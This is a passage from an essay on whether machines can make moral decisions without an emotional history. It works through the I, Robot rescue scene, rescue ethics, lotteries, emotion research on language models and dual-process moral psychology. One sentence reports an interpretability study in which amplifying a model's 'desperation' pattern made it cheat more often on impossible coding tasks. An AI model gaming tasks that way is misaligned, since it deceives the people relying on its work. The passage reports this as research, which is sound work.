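# Can a machine make moral decisions without an emotional history?

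## What does the question mean?

Alex Proyas's science fiction film *I, Robot* (2004) is set in Chicago in 2035, where humanoid robots fill public service jobs. Police detective Del Spooner distrusts them because of a past crash in which two cars went into the water, one carrying him and the other a twelve-year-old girl, Sarah. A robot could save only one of them, and Spooner shouted at it to save her. According to The Daily Beast's account of the scene, the robot put his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%, and pulled him out. Spooner accepts that this was the logical choice but still resents it. Time's *ROBOT* (2007), a short profile of another of the film's robots, reports his complaint that the honourable choice was to save the child and that "a human being would've known that".

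Machine ethics is the part of philosophy that studies whether artificial systems can make moral decisions, and by what standards they should make them. A small moral question already arises when a robot vacuum cleaner comes upon a ladybird, and another when an old man has not moved for an hour and his care robot must either call the family or wait.

### Four questions in one

Whether a machine can make moral decisions is really four questions, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. Can the machine reach the right verdict? Will it act on that verdict? Can it do both in a situation that nobody planned for? Is it a moral agent, meaning a being that acts for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does?

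A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. Moral motivation is being moved to act on that verdict, and people often have the judgement without the motivation. Plato and Aristotle worried about what the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls akratic actions, which people perform in spite of their own better judgement. A machine can also reach a verdict without acting on it. Teaching software in medical ethics, for example, may work out what a doctor ought to do about a patient who refuses treatment, but it has no means of doing it.

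Acting well in the expected case also guarantees little about the unexpected one. A roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory programmed a robot to push stand-ins for people, called H-bots, out of danger. With one H-bot at risk, the robot succeeded. With two, The Daily Beast reports, it failed to settle on either in 42% of trials and lost both. An unforeseen situation is a case that the rule writers did not consider, or one that differs in some morally relevant way from every example a machine learned from. (The roboticist obviously foresaw the second H-bot, having put it there. The robot's instructions did not settle what to do about it.)

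Being a moral agent is different from making good decisions. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor imagined a computer that distributes help after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the human officials did. Suppose it does this even in circumstances its designers never considered, and then makes a terrible mistake. Engineers will repair it, but few people will think it deserves blame. Blaming an official who misjudges everything does make sense, because the official is still a moral agent.

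Spooner's complaint mixes these questions. When he says a human being "would've known", he is making a claim about verdicts. His jibe that robots are "lights and clockwork" is about what sort of thing a robot is, and he could have said it even if the robot had saved the girl.

### A rescue, not a trolley problem

Writers often treat the film scene as a version of the trolley problem. The article in The Daily Beast discusses Spooner and Sarah alongside a driverless car that must hit either three children or five adults. But these cases differ in what the decision-maker does to the person who dies.

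In a rescue conflict, a rescuer who cannot save everyone must choose whom to save, and does so without harming anyone. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) gave an example in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. A patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to live, but before the doctors give it, five more patients arrive, each of whom could survive on a fifth of that dose. Foot thought that we would feel bound to let the one die, with regret. The doctors are only choosing whom to help, whereas killing somebody to make a life-saving serum from the body would injure one person to help others. Foot held that the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

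A sacrificial dilemma is a choice whether to harm one person in order to save others. Foot's paper also contains an early form of the most famous one, in which the driver of a runaway tram can steer only between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander. In her switch version, the driver has fainted and the trolley is heading for the five, but the bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge version, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

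In both versions, saving five people means killing one. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, yet everybody she asked about the footbridge said it would be wrong to push the man. She explained that both acts redirect an existing threat from five people to one, but by different means. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights in itself, even if the trolley then misses him, while turning a trolley onto another track infringes nobody's rights until it hits someone.

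The film scene differs from the trolley cases because the robot put nobody in danger. Without the bystander, the workman on the side track and the man on the bridge would both live, whereas Sarah would drown without the robot, and presumably Spooner would too. Whether the robot chose well therefore depends on how to weigh two claims to its help, not on the moral difference between killing and letting die. Much of the psychology of moral judgement uses sacrificial dilemmas, which limits what that evidence can show about rescues. Someone's horror at pushing a man off a bridge, for example, may reveal little about whom that person would drag out of a river.

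### Written rules and trained systems

In a rule-based system, people write the machine's moral constraints in advance. The best-known set comes from the Isaac Asimov stories that gave the film its title. The first law is that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second is that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third is that it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. At the crash site, the first law is little help in choosing whom to save, because leaving either person in the water seems to break it.

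The makers of a learned system fit it to examples, ratings or texts instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmers therefore do not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. They have to find out separately how it generalises, meaning how it behaves in cases unlike those it trained on.

Developers train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in stages, which Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes for the company's own model, Claude. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the model's internal numbers so that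 the word that really followed becomes more probable. Good prediction requires some grasp of people, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. In post-training, the developers teach the model to play a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They can specify that the assistant should be honest and should not cause harm, but they cannot cover every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model may fill the gaps with what it absorbed about human behaviour in pretraining, including patterns of emotional response.

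### Emotion and emotional history

Researchers mostly agree on the typical components of an emotion but disagree about which of them make it an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, fixes attention on it, and has an unpleasant feeling and an urge to flee. The hiker's heart rate and blood pressure also rise, and their facial expression changes. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, thought the emotion was simply the feeling of those bodily changes. Other theorists have treated the appraisal or the urge to act as central.

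Whether a machine could have an emotion depends on which ingredient of emotion one means. Appraisal looks the most attainable. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's account, identifies patterns of activity inside one Claude model that correspond to particular emotion concepts. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) accepts this as partial evidence of appraisal.

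Goldenberg and Gross are more sceptical that the model has an emotion's push to act. The Anthropic researchers made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks by artificially strengthening its pattern for desperation, so the patterns do affect behaviour. But fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the danger lasts, and Goldenberg and Gross see no such sustained reorganisation in the model. They do not require a racing heart, which a language model cannot have, or feelings, which Anthropic's results do not address. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. The term *functional emotion* refers to a possibility between these two, an internal state that influences behaviour as an emotion does in people, whether or not the system feels anything.

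An emotional history consists of the past experiences of attachment, distress, guilt, punishment and sympathy through which a person comes to care about others. A child who breaks a friend's toy, watches the friend cry and feels bad about it adds to their emotional history. Spooner's includes years of guilt about Sarah. In principle, the capacity for emotion can exist without such a history, since an engineer might one day build a machine with working emotions and no past. Language models are an odd case because they train on a vast number of other people's accounts of love, shame and grief but have had nothing like a childhood themselves.

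### Sentiment or reason

How much a missing emotional history matters depends partly on where morality comes from. Sentimentalists think it comes from feeling. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) defended this view by pointing out that moral convictions influence what people do. Someone who thinks an act is unjust, for example, will often hold back from it. Hume thought reason alone never moves anyone to act, and he wrote that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A person can use reason to work out that a berry is poisonous, but they put it down because they want to stay alive. Hume concluded that moral convictions cannot come from reason alone.

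In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith described how feeling turns into judgement. We have no direct experience of what others feel, even when our own brother is on the rack, so we imagine what we would feel in their place. We judge our own conduct similarly, by asking whether an impartial spectator who imagined being in our place would approve of our motives. Smith thought that a person who grew up without human company could not learn to do this, and so could form no view of his own character. If Smith is right, a machine with neither passions nor an upbringing lacks what moral judgement needs. A defender of machines can reply that Hume's argument requires only something that moves the agent to act, and that a built-in goal might do this without feeling.

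Rationalists ground morality in reason. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) found its source in practical reason, which requires people to act on principle. He counted emotions among the inclinations, which he considered foreign to the self, so a person who merely follows them does not act autonomously. One of his principles, which Thomson quotes in discussing the trolley, is to treat humanity always as an end and never as a means only. Following that principle does not obviously require emotion. If Kant is right, Spooner has misidentified what the robot lacked. But a machine might still fall short of Kant's standard. His shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business does what duty requires without doing it *from* duty. Acting from duty requires a will, and it is far from clear that a robot has one.

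### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Moor's scale allows a machine to be moral in some respects without being a moral agent in the fullest sense.

| Kind | What it takes | Moor's example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended this | A digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
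| Explicit ethical agent | It picks out ethical information, decides what to do, and can resolve conflicts between principles | Asimov's robots |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) | A normal adult human |

Moor wrote that an explicit agent acts from ethics, while a cash machine only acts according to ethics. The distinction echoes Kant's point about the shopkeeper but doesn't require the agent to have a will. Moor recommended that designers aim for explicit agents, because full ones might never exist. The robot at the crash is harder to classify than his example suggests. If it considered what it owed to each person and decided that the odds settled the matter, it was an explicit agent. If its makers wired it to lift out whoever had the better odds, it was responding automatically,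 like the cash machine.

No level of the scale requires emotion. Moor treated the lack of empathy as a handicap in knowledge, because a robot that cannot feel with people will sometimes overlook what they need. He thought designers might compensate with a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them, so that the robot could infer those needs. He considered the lack of common sense a more serious obstacle, and in 2009 he could find sophisticated explicit agents only in fiction. Language models have since acquired much of the common sense he found missing. Spooner would dispute Moor's hope that inference can stand in for empathy.

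## Did the robot in I, Robot choose wrongly?

Suppose Spooner had a 45% chance of living if the robot went to him, Sarah had an 11% chance if it went to her, and whoever it left would drown. In a hundred such crashes, a robot that always went to the adult would save 45 people, and one that always went to the child would save 11. To argue that the robot should have gone to Sarah, Spooner therefore needs a reason that justifies 34 more deaths.

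### Lives and years

The robot's choice maximises the expected number of lives saved, which counts each life in proportion to the chance of saving it. Spooner's chance was 45% and Sarah's was 11%. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, would naturally defend this rule. In *Probabilities in tragic choices*, Rivera-López concludes that some version of consequentialism seems the most promising way to choose between victims who differ only in their chances. The main objection is that the rule always abandons the person with the worse odds, however small the gap, so the robot would still have left Sarah if her chance had been 44%.

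Saving a child usually saves more years of life, but the robot would still have chosen Spooner by that measure if he was 35, Sarah was twelve, and both could expect to reach 80. Going to him would have saved 0.45 × 45 = 20.25 expected years, and going to her would have saved 0.11 × 68 = 7.48. Her chance of survival would have had to be about 30% for the two choices to save the same number of expected years. Health economists often count years of life, usually adjusted for their quality, when they compare treatments. Critics object that this gives people a weaker claim to help as they age, but that objection protects the older person, so it doesn't support saving Sarah.

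Spooner's chance of survival was 0.45 and Sarah's was 0.11, so the robot should have gone to Sarah only if her survival mattered, for whatever reason, more than 0.45 ÷ 0.11 = 4.09 times as much as his. Counting the years each had left to live makes her survival matter 68 ÷ 45 = 1.51 times as much. Other considerations would have to multiply that by about 2.7 to reach the threshold.

In *There Is No “I” in “Robot”*, a philosophical essay on the film, Grau (2011) considers what might justify saving the girl despite her lower chance of survival. A child is probably capable of great joy, while Spooner is cynical and grumpy. She may also have many friends and relatives who would grieve for her, while he seems to have a few disgruntled exes and an elderly grandmother. If saving her would do enough good, it could be worth attempting even at worse odds. Grau thinks this defence of Spooner's view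 is not ridiculous but is a bit of a stretch. It would also commit rescuers to preferring popular people to lonely ones, which few of Spooner's sympathisers would welcome.

### Does youth count four times over?

A more respectable reason for favouring Sarah is that she has had less life so far. In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris discussed the "fair innings" argument that everyone deserves a reasonable span, perhaps seventy years, and that people who have not yet had it should take priority over people who have. But in its simple form the argument doesn't favour Sarah, because she and Spooner are both well short of seventy. Their claims are equal, so their odds of survival can decide between them.

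The economist Alan Williams (1997) proposed a graded version, in which a benefit counts for more the further its recipient falls short of a normal lifetime. This favours Sarah, but how much depends on the weights chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that each future year counts in inverse proportion to the years a person has already lived. Spooner then scores 0.45 × 45 ÷ 35 = 0.58 and Sarah scores 0.11 × 68 ÷ 12 = 0.62, so the robot should go to her. If Spooner is 33 instead of 35, he scores higher and the robot should go to him. The formula also uses age twice, to count both the years lived and the years left, which a critic could fairly call double counting.

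Some defenders of priority for the young would not put a twelve-year-old first. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a "complete lives system" that gives the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40, because they have begun to form plans that an early death would cut off and others have invested years of care and schooling in them. Spooner is within that range, while Sarah, at twelve, is just below it. The system also considers the likelihood of success, which again favours Spooner.

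So a principle could justify saving Sarah, but only if it gave youth a great deal of weight. Even someone who thinks a child's life matters twice as much as an adult's should agree with the robot.

### Giving Sarah a chance

These principles all determine whom to save, but a different tradition holds that a rescuer can respect people equally by giving each of them a chance. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) discussed Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either one patient or five. He said he would flip a coin, which gives all six people an even chance. He answered the objection that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the six stands to lose only their own life, so no one faces a loss five times as great. Taurek would save five valuable objects from one burning room rather than a sixth from another, because their value to him adds up.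 He did not add up people's value this way, because he cared about what each person's death would mean to that person.

Other philosophers replied that counting how many people can be saved is a way of respecting them. Derek Parfit argued that saving more people matters more because each person counts equally.

Taurek's case varied the number of people at risk and kept the odds of saving them equal. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, discussed a case much closer to the film, in which a swimmer can try to save either Smith (10% chance of success) or Jones (20%), but not both. Lawlor argued that Taurek, to be consistent, should toss a coin here too. The main objection is that, at the crash site, tossing a coin would lower the chance that somebody survived from 45% to 28% (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.11).

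Lawlor thought that tossing a coin and always saving the person with the better chance of survival each overlook something. Tossing a coin seems reasonable when the chances are 19.9% and 20%, but absurd when they are 0.01% and 99.99%. He inferred that succeeding in a rescue and giving each person some chance of being rescued both have value, and that their relative importance depends on the gap between the chances. He gave no formula for when one outweighs the other. Sarah's 11% and Spooner's 45% fall between his two examples.

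A weighted lottery is meant to respect both values by giving each person a chance of being chosen in proportion to their odds of survival. Spooner would get 0.45 ÷ 0.56 = 80.4% and Sarah 19.6%. Saunders, in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends such lotteries when the groups differ in size. An argument for using one here could start from Stefánsson's suggestion, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, that survival chances have decreasing marginal value. On this view, raising someone's chance from nothing to 5% matters more than raising it from 40% to 45%. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a chance grows with its square root, and let *p* be the probability that the robot goes to Spooner. The best lottery then maximises √(0.45*p*) + √(0.11(1 − *p*)). This sum is largest when *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = 0.45 ÷ 0.11, which gives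 the weighted lottery.

The objection to any lottery is that somebody has to act on the result, and about one time in five this one would make the robot pass a man it could probably save to reach a girl it probably could not. Adams goes further in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, arguing that the most plausible version does not even treat everyone with equal respect.

Equalising people's chances of surviving, rather than their chances of being chosen, would be worse still. The robot would have to give Sarah an 80.4% chance of being chosen and Spooner 19.6%, because she was so much harder to save. A referee gave Lawlor a comic version of the problem, in which the swimmer ties bricks to his feet before going to Jones, so that Jones's chances are as bad as Smith's.

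| Procedure | Spooner survives | Sarah survives | Somebody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Spooner | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Go to Sarah | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Toss a coin | 22.5% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Lottery weighted by odds | 36.2% | 2.2% | 38.3% |
| Lottery that equalises survival | 8.8% | 8.8% | 17.7% |

This gives Spooner little support, because he said the robot should have saved Sarah, not just given her a chance. Taurek may not even have thought a rescuer had to flip a coin. In *What Would Taurek Do?*, Doggett (2014) points out that Taurek wrote only that he *would* flip one, and argues that Taurek thought a rescuer may save either side, as long as the choice isn't based on something like who is richest or cleverest. If that also holds when the odds of survival are unequal, the robot was free to save Spooner.

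Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. If the same holds for odds of about four to one, the robot made the right choice but still treated Sarah unfairly.

### One thought too many

Grau suspects that Spooner really objects to the robot's calculating. He cites a later scene in which Spooner orders another robot, Sonny, to save the scientist Susan Calvin instead of helping him defeat VIKI, the computer that is taking over the city. In both scenes, a human supposedly sees at once what to do, while a robot stops to work it out.

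Grau connects this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams wrote that if the man saves his wife because she is his wife *and* because morality permits husbands to do so, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. Williams was attacking moral theories that require people to justify their deepest attachments from an impartial point of view. One of these was utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the greatest total happiness.

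Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, builds on Grau's reading and treats the crash as a thought experiment. Philosophers often test a theory by comparing what it implies about a case with people's firm intuitions. If the robot obviously should have saved the girl, and the extra thought led it to choose wrongly, the scene counts against utilitarianism. Mukerji admits that the point is controversial. This kind of test needs an intuition that people share, and Grau is not sure that we can make good sense of Spooner's.

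The analogy with Williams is also loose. The husband has a special tie to one of the people in danger, but Sarah was a stranger to the robot. The robot had a reason to help her because she was a child, but it also had a reason to help Spooner because he was drowning. Spooner also weighs the odds. He says that an 11% chance is "more than enough", which implies that some smaller chance would not have been enough. Presumably he would not have wanted the robot to go to Sarah instead of him if she had already been dead.

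Grau doubts that Williams's complaint applies to robots. Impartial morality can alienate people from the commitments that make their lives their own, but a robot's makers largely decide whether it has any such commitments. He thinks a good objection to utilitarian robots is that they might sacrifice an innocent person for the benefit of others. That objection applies to VIKI, who is willing to harm some humans to protect humanity, but not to the robot at the river, which sacrificed nobody.

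### "Save her!"

The calculations so far leave out that Spooner was shouting at the robot to save Sarah. If an adult may waive a claim to rescue, he had waived his, and Sarah's was the only claim left. In that case, the robot had an 11% chance of meeting that claim if it tried to save her and no chance if it saved him instead.

Nobody could have demanded that Spooner give up his chance of rescue. Taurek thought that a man who owns the drug he needs may keep it even if it could save five strangers. Lawlor, who rejects most of Taurek's arguments, agrees that a moral requirement to give it up would be too demanding. But people may choose to give up what nobody can demand from them. A parent who tells a firefighter to take the child first makes that choice, and most firefighters would probably listen.

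In medicine too, a competent adult in England and many other countries may refuse treatment even if death will follow. The patient must be able to understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a decision. In *Re MB* (1997), the English Court of Appeal considered a woman who had agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the needle for the anaesthetic. It held that her fear had temporarily deprived her of the capacity to decide, so the doctors could lawfully go ahead. The court added that fear can also be a rational reason for refusing.

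Spooner was in a sinking car, where it was hard to weigh information, and he may not have known either percentage. But we might expect someone in a panic to shout "save me", and his shout went against his own interest. He still stands by it years later, which is decent evidence that he meant it, although the robot did not have that evidence at the time.

A rescuer who can't tell whether a waiver is valid can still compare the possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that Spooner's waiver was valid, and suppose that a valid waiver removes his survival from the count. Going to him is then worth 0.45 × (1 − *q*), while going to Sarah is worth 0.11 whatever *q* is. The two are equal when *q* is about 76%. If the robot was more confident than that, it should have gone to Sarah, as Spooner asked. Otherwise, it should have pulled him out, even if that made him angry.

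This calculation is weak because it assumes that a valid waiver reduces the value of Spooner's survival to zero. Waiving a claim releases others from a duty, but it does not make a person's life worthless. A more cautious view is that the shout permitted the robot to go to Sarah without requiring it to. Even on this view, a robot that gave the shout no weight left out a morally relevant fact. This objection is better than the one Spooner makes in the film, and it does not depend on how much a child's life is worth.

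### What would a human have done?

Spooner's claim that a human being would have known better is partly a prediction, and there is some evidence about it. The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine, the MIT website behind The Daily Beast's example of the driverless car. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally, among other factors.

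Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Participants strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. Most countries fell into three cultural clusters. The preference for the young was strongest in a "Southern" cluster that included much of Latin America, and much weaker in an "Eastern" one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

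This supports Spooner up to a point, since many people do want to save the child. But visitors to the website faced a sacrificial dilemma rather than a rescue conflict. They also knew exactly who would die, so they never had to give up a 45% chance of saving an adult for an 11% chance of saving a child. The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men.

Respondents also had to favour one group over the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added an option to treat both groups equally, most people preferred a car that did not discriminate by age. People may favour the young only when a survey forces them to favour somebody.

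People seem to disagree about whom to rescue when the odds are unequal. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo studied choices between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and fewer with a higher chance, and found large differences in how people handle the risk. So when Spooner appeals to what "a human being" would have done, he would be describing only some people.

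People may act differently in real disasters than they say they would in surveys. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) examined 18 shipwrecks and found that children had the lowest survival rate of any group and crew members the highest. The *Titanic*, where women and children fared better than men, was unusual. Children are weaker swimmers, so these figures do not show that adults chose to leave them behind, but they give little support to the idea that humans reliably put children first.

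Some professional rescuers would have done what the robot did. When there are too many casualties to treat at once, rescuers use triage, sorting people by both urgency and chance of survival. Under START, a triage system widely used in the United States, responders open the airway of a casualty who is not breathing and move on if breathing does not resume. The children's version, JumpSTART, adds five rescue breaths for a child who still has a pulse, because children more often stop breathing while their hearts could still recover, not because a child's life is considered worth more.

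In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. One forbids cars to distinguish between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable, though it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2021, parliament added to road traffic law a ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues noted that the commission's rule conflicts with their visitors' preference for the young. A survey cannot settle that conflict, because a popular preference may be unjust.

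The commission was writing about cars that endanger people, not robots that rescue them. If the same principle applied to rescues, the robot would not have been allowed to favor Sarah for being twelve. Whether it could have used the odds depends on why hers were lower. A faster-sinking car would be a fact about her situation, but if the reason was her small size, the robot was arguably counting her physical constitution against her.

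### No sign of regret

The robot's choice was not plainly wrong. Serious people defend the way it weighed the two claims, although others reject it, and the robot may have ignored a valid waiver. It showed no sign of regret, which may be much of why it seems cold. Spooner feels a great deal of regret. He sees the girl's face in his dreams every night, according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's film review *I, Robot (2004)*.

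Suppose two lifeguards face the same choice, and both save the man for the same reasons. Afterwards, one lies awake for months with regret, while the other sleeps well. The regret came too late to affect who drowned, so any fault in the second case seems to lie in the lifeguard rather than the decision.

Distress like Spooner's may still be evidence about how someone decided. If Broome is right that the better choice can also be unfair, Sarah's claim to be rescued was outweighed but did not disappear. A rescuer who understands this will go back into the water if there is any chance left, and will think someone owes Sarah's parents an explanation. A rescuer who regards Sarah as the smaller of two numbers has no reason to do either. The fault would lie in that rescuer's decision itself, which would have treated her claim as void. In principle, though, designers could program a robot to go back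 for her and report what happened without giving it anything like Spooner's nightmares.

Grau argues that it could be wrong to build a robot that must act impartially and then give it a self whose commitments it would have to suppress. A robot that pulls people out of rivers every week will often have to leave somebody behind. If it could suffer over each of them as Spooner suffers over Sarah, its makers would have to justify giving it that capacity.

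## Do people need to feel something in order to judge that an act is wrong?

The lifeguard who sleeps soundly after leaving a swimmer to drown still judged which swimmer to save. Nobody can tell from the outside whether feeling helped produce that judgement. Hume and Smith would expect that it did, while Kant would not think feeling was necessary. Psychologists and neurologists have studied the question by asking people whose emotions are weak or damaged what is right and wrong.

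### Three accounts of what emotion does

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that most moral judgements begin as quick intuitions that carry a feeling of approval or disapproval, and that people produce reasons afterwards, when asked for them. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer as a result. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They cite birth defects or emotional damage, then remember that the siblings used contraception and suffered no emotional damage, and often end up saying that they can't explain why it was wrong but know that it was.

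Haidt took this as a sign that the reasons had never produced the verdict. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) questioned participants more closely and found that many did not believe the siblings would be unharmed, in which case they had a good reason all along. Haidt also gave reasoning a social role, because one person's arguments can change another person's intuitions. If he is right, someone with blunted emotion should find it hard to judge acts wrong, or should judge them strangely. This prediction does not strictly follow, though, because Haidt classed intuition as a kind of thinking, and some intuitions may involve very little feeling.

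Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, expects a much narrower effect. In his dual-process theory, a fast emotional reaction against harming somebody up close competes with slower reasoning about how many people will live. In Thomson's switch case, the reaction is weak and the reasoning usually prevails. In the footbridge case, the thought of shoving a man to his death provokes a strong reaction, which most people follow. People with blunted emotion should therefore answer most moral questions normally and differ from others mainly in being more willing to push. Psychologists call pushing the utilitarian answer, because it saves more lives, and refusing the deontological answer, because it respects a duty not to harm. As *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* points out, people might give the utilitarian answer because they feel the emotional reaction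 and overrule it, or because they hardly feel it.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gave emotion a part in decisions of every kind. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he proposed that when a person considers an option, the brain partly recreates the bodily state that followed similar choices in the past. He called these signals somatic markers. A lurch in the stomach can rule out a bad option before the person has worked through its consequences. His colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which two of the four decks paid well but lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for the bad decks and gradually gave them up. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a brain region on which normal social emotion depends, did not sweat in advance and kept choosing them. (Tiago Maia and James McClelland later found that healthy players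 mostly knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not have needed the bodily signals.)

On Damasio's account, someone without working markers still knows the rules but chooses badly, especially when there are many considerations and little time. A patient he called Elliot fits this description. In the laboratory, Elliot could think of plenty of ways to handle an awkward social situation, but said he still wouldn't know what to do. Because the markers come from experience, an emotional history matters more in Damasio's theory than in Greene's.

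### Brain scans and response times

Greene and colleagues (2001) scanned the brains of nine people in each of two experiments while they answered 60 questions, some about moral dilemmas and others about choices such as which coupon to use in a shop. They sorted the moral dilemmas into personal ones, like the footbridge, and impersonal ones, like the switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several regions that neuroscientists then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal ones produced more in regions associated with working memory. People also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, as though they had to overcome an initial reaction.

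In a follow-up paper (2004), Greene's group used a dilemma in which villagers are hiding from soldiers and can save themselves only by smothering a crying baby. When people approved of such acts, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports abstract reasoning and self-control.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that researchers have largely assumed the dual-process theory instead of testing it. Researchers don't observe the reasoning itself, so they label a yes utilitarian and a no deontological, then look for brain activity that goes with each label. The labels are accurate only if people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes a mistake. If half of a group would throw the switch, perhaps that half counted lives and the other half obeyed a duty. But perhaps everyone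 guessed, or everyone tried to work out what would be best and half of them made a mistake.

The scans don't show which of these possibilities is correct. In 2001 the activity differed between kinds of dilemma, not between people who said yes and people who said no. The brain regions involved also have several functions. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active during difficult dilemmas, which Greene's group took as a sign of conflict between the two processes. Quinlan and Cohen think it could equally reflect error checking within a single process. The 2004 results even linked activity in a region associated with emotion to utilitarian answers.

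The evidence from response times has not held up well either. According to Quinlan and Cohen, a reanalysis of the 2001 data traced the effect to a few dilemmas in which almost everybody rejected the harm. Without those, people were simply slower on all personal dilemmas. In another experiment, people answered as fast as they could and then answered again after thinking. If reflection has to overrule an emotional first reaction, people who end with the utilitarian answer should often start with the deontological one. But about 74% of answer pairs were utilitarian both times, and only 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian. Roughly seven in eight of the final utilitarian answers were therefore the same as the first answer.

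In 2008, Greene's group also tried distraction, having people watch for a particular digit in a moving stream while they read the dilemmas. This slowed their utilitarian answers but did not make them less common. In a later study of more than 1,400 people, neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people gave utilitarian answers.

Some of the dilemmas were also poor tests of the theory. One that Greene's group classed as impersonal is about whether to keep the cash from a rich stranger's lost wallet, which isn't really a conflict between two schools of ethics. Five professional philosophers who reviewed the set found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in fewer than half of the dilemmas.

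Defenders of the theory can object that Quinlan and Cohen call it unfalsifiable but also list predictions it got wrong, which would mean it can be falsified. Quinlan and Cohen would answer that its supporters revise it after each failure. Greene, for example, shifted his emphasis from the type of dilemma to the type of answer.

Newer methods also avoid inferring a whole style of reasoning from a single yes. The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, uses sets of dilemmas that vary whether acting would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. Researchers then estimate how far someone's answers depend on consequences (C), norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Quinlan and Cohen object that the model still assumes that each sensitivity leads to a particular answer, and that people never err in applying it. The first assumption seems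 reasonable enough for the model to measure something real, because a person whose answers change when the benefits change is sensitive to consequences, whatever mental process produces those answers. But the model can't show that emotion makes people sensitive to norms, which was the interesting part of Greene's claim.

### Patients with brain damage

Brain damage provides better evidence, because it doesn't matter what anyone calls the answers. If people who have lost much of their social emotion answer the same questions differently from everyone else, the loss probably helps explain the difference.

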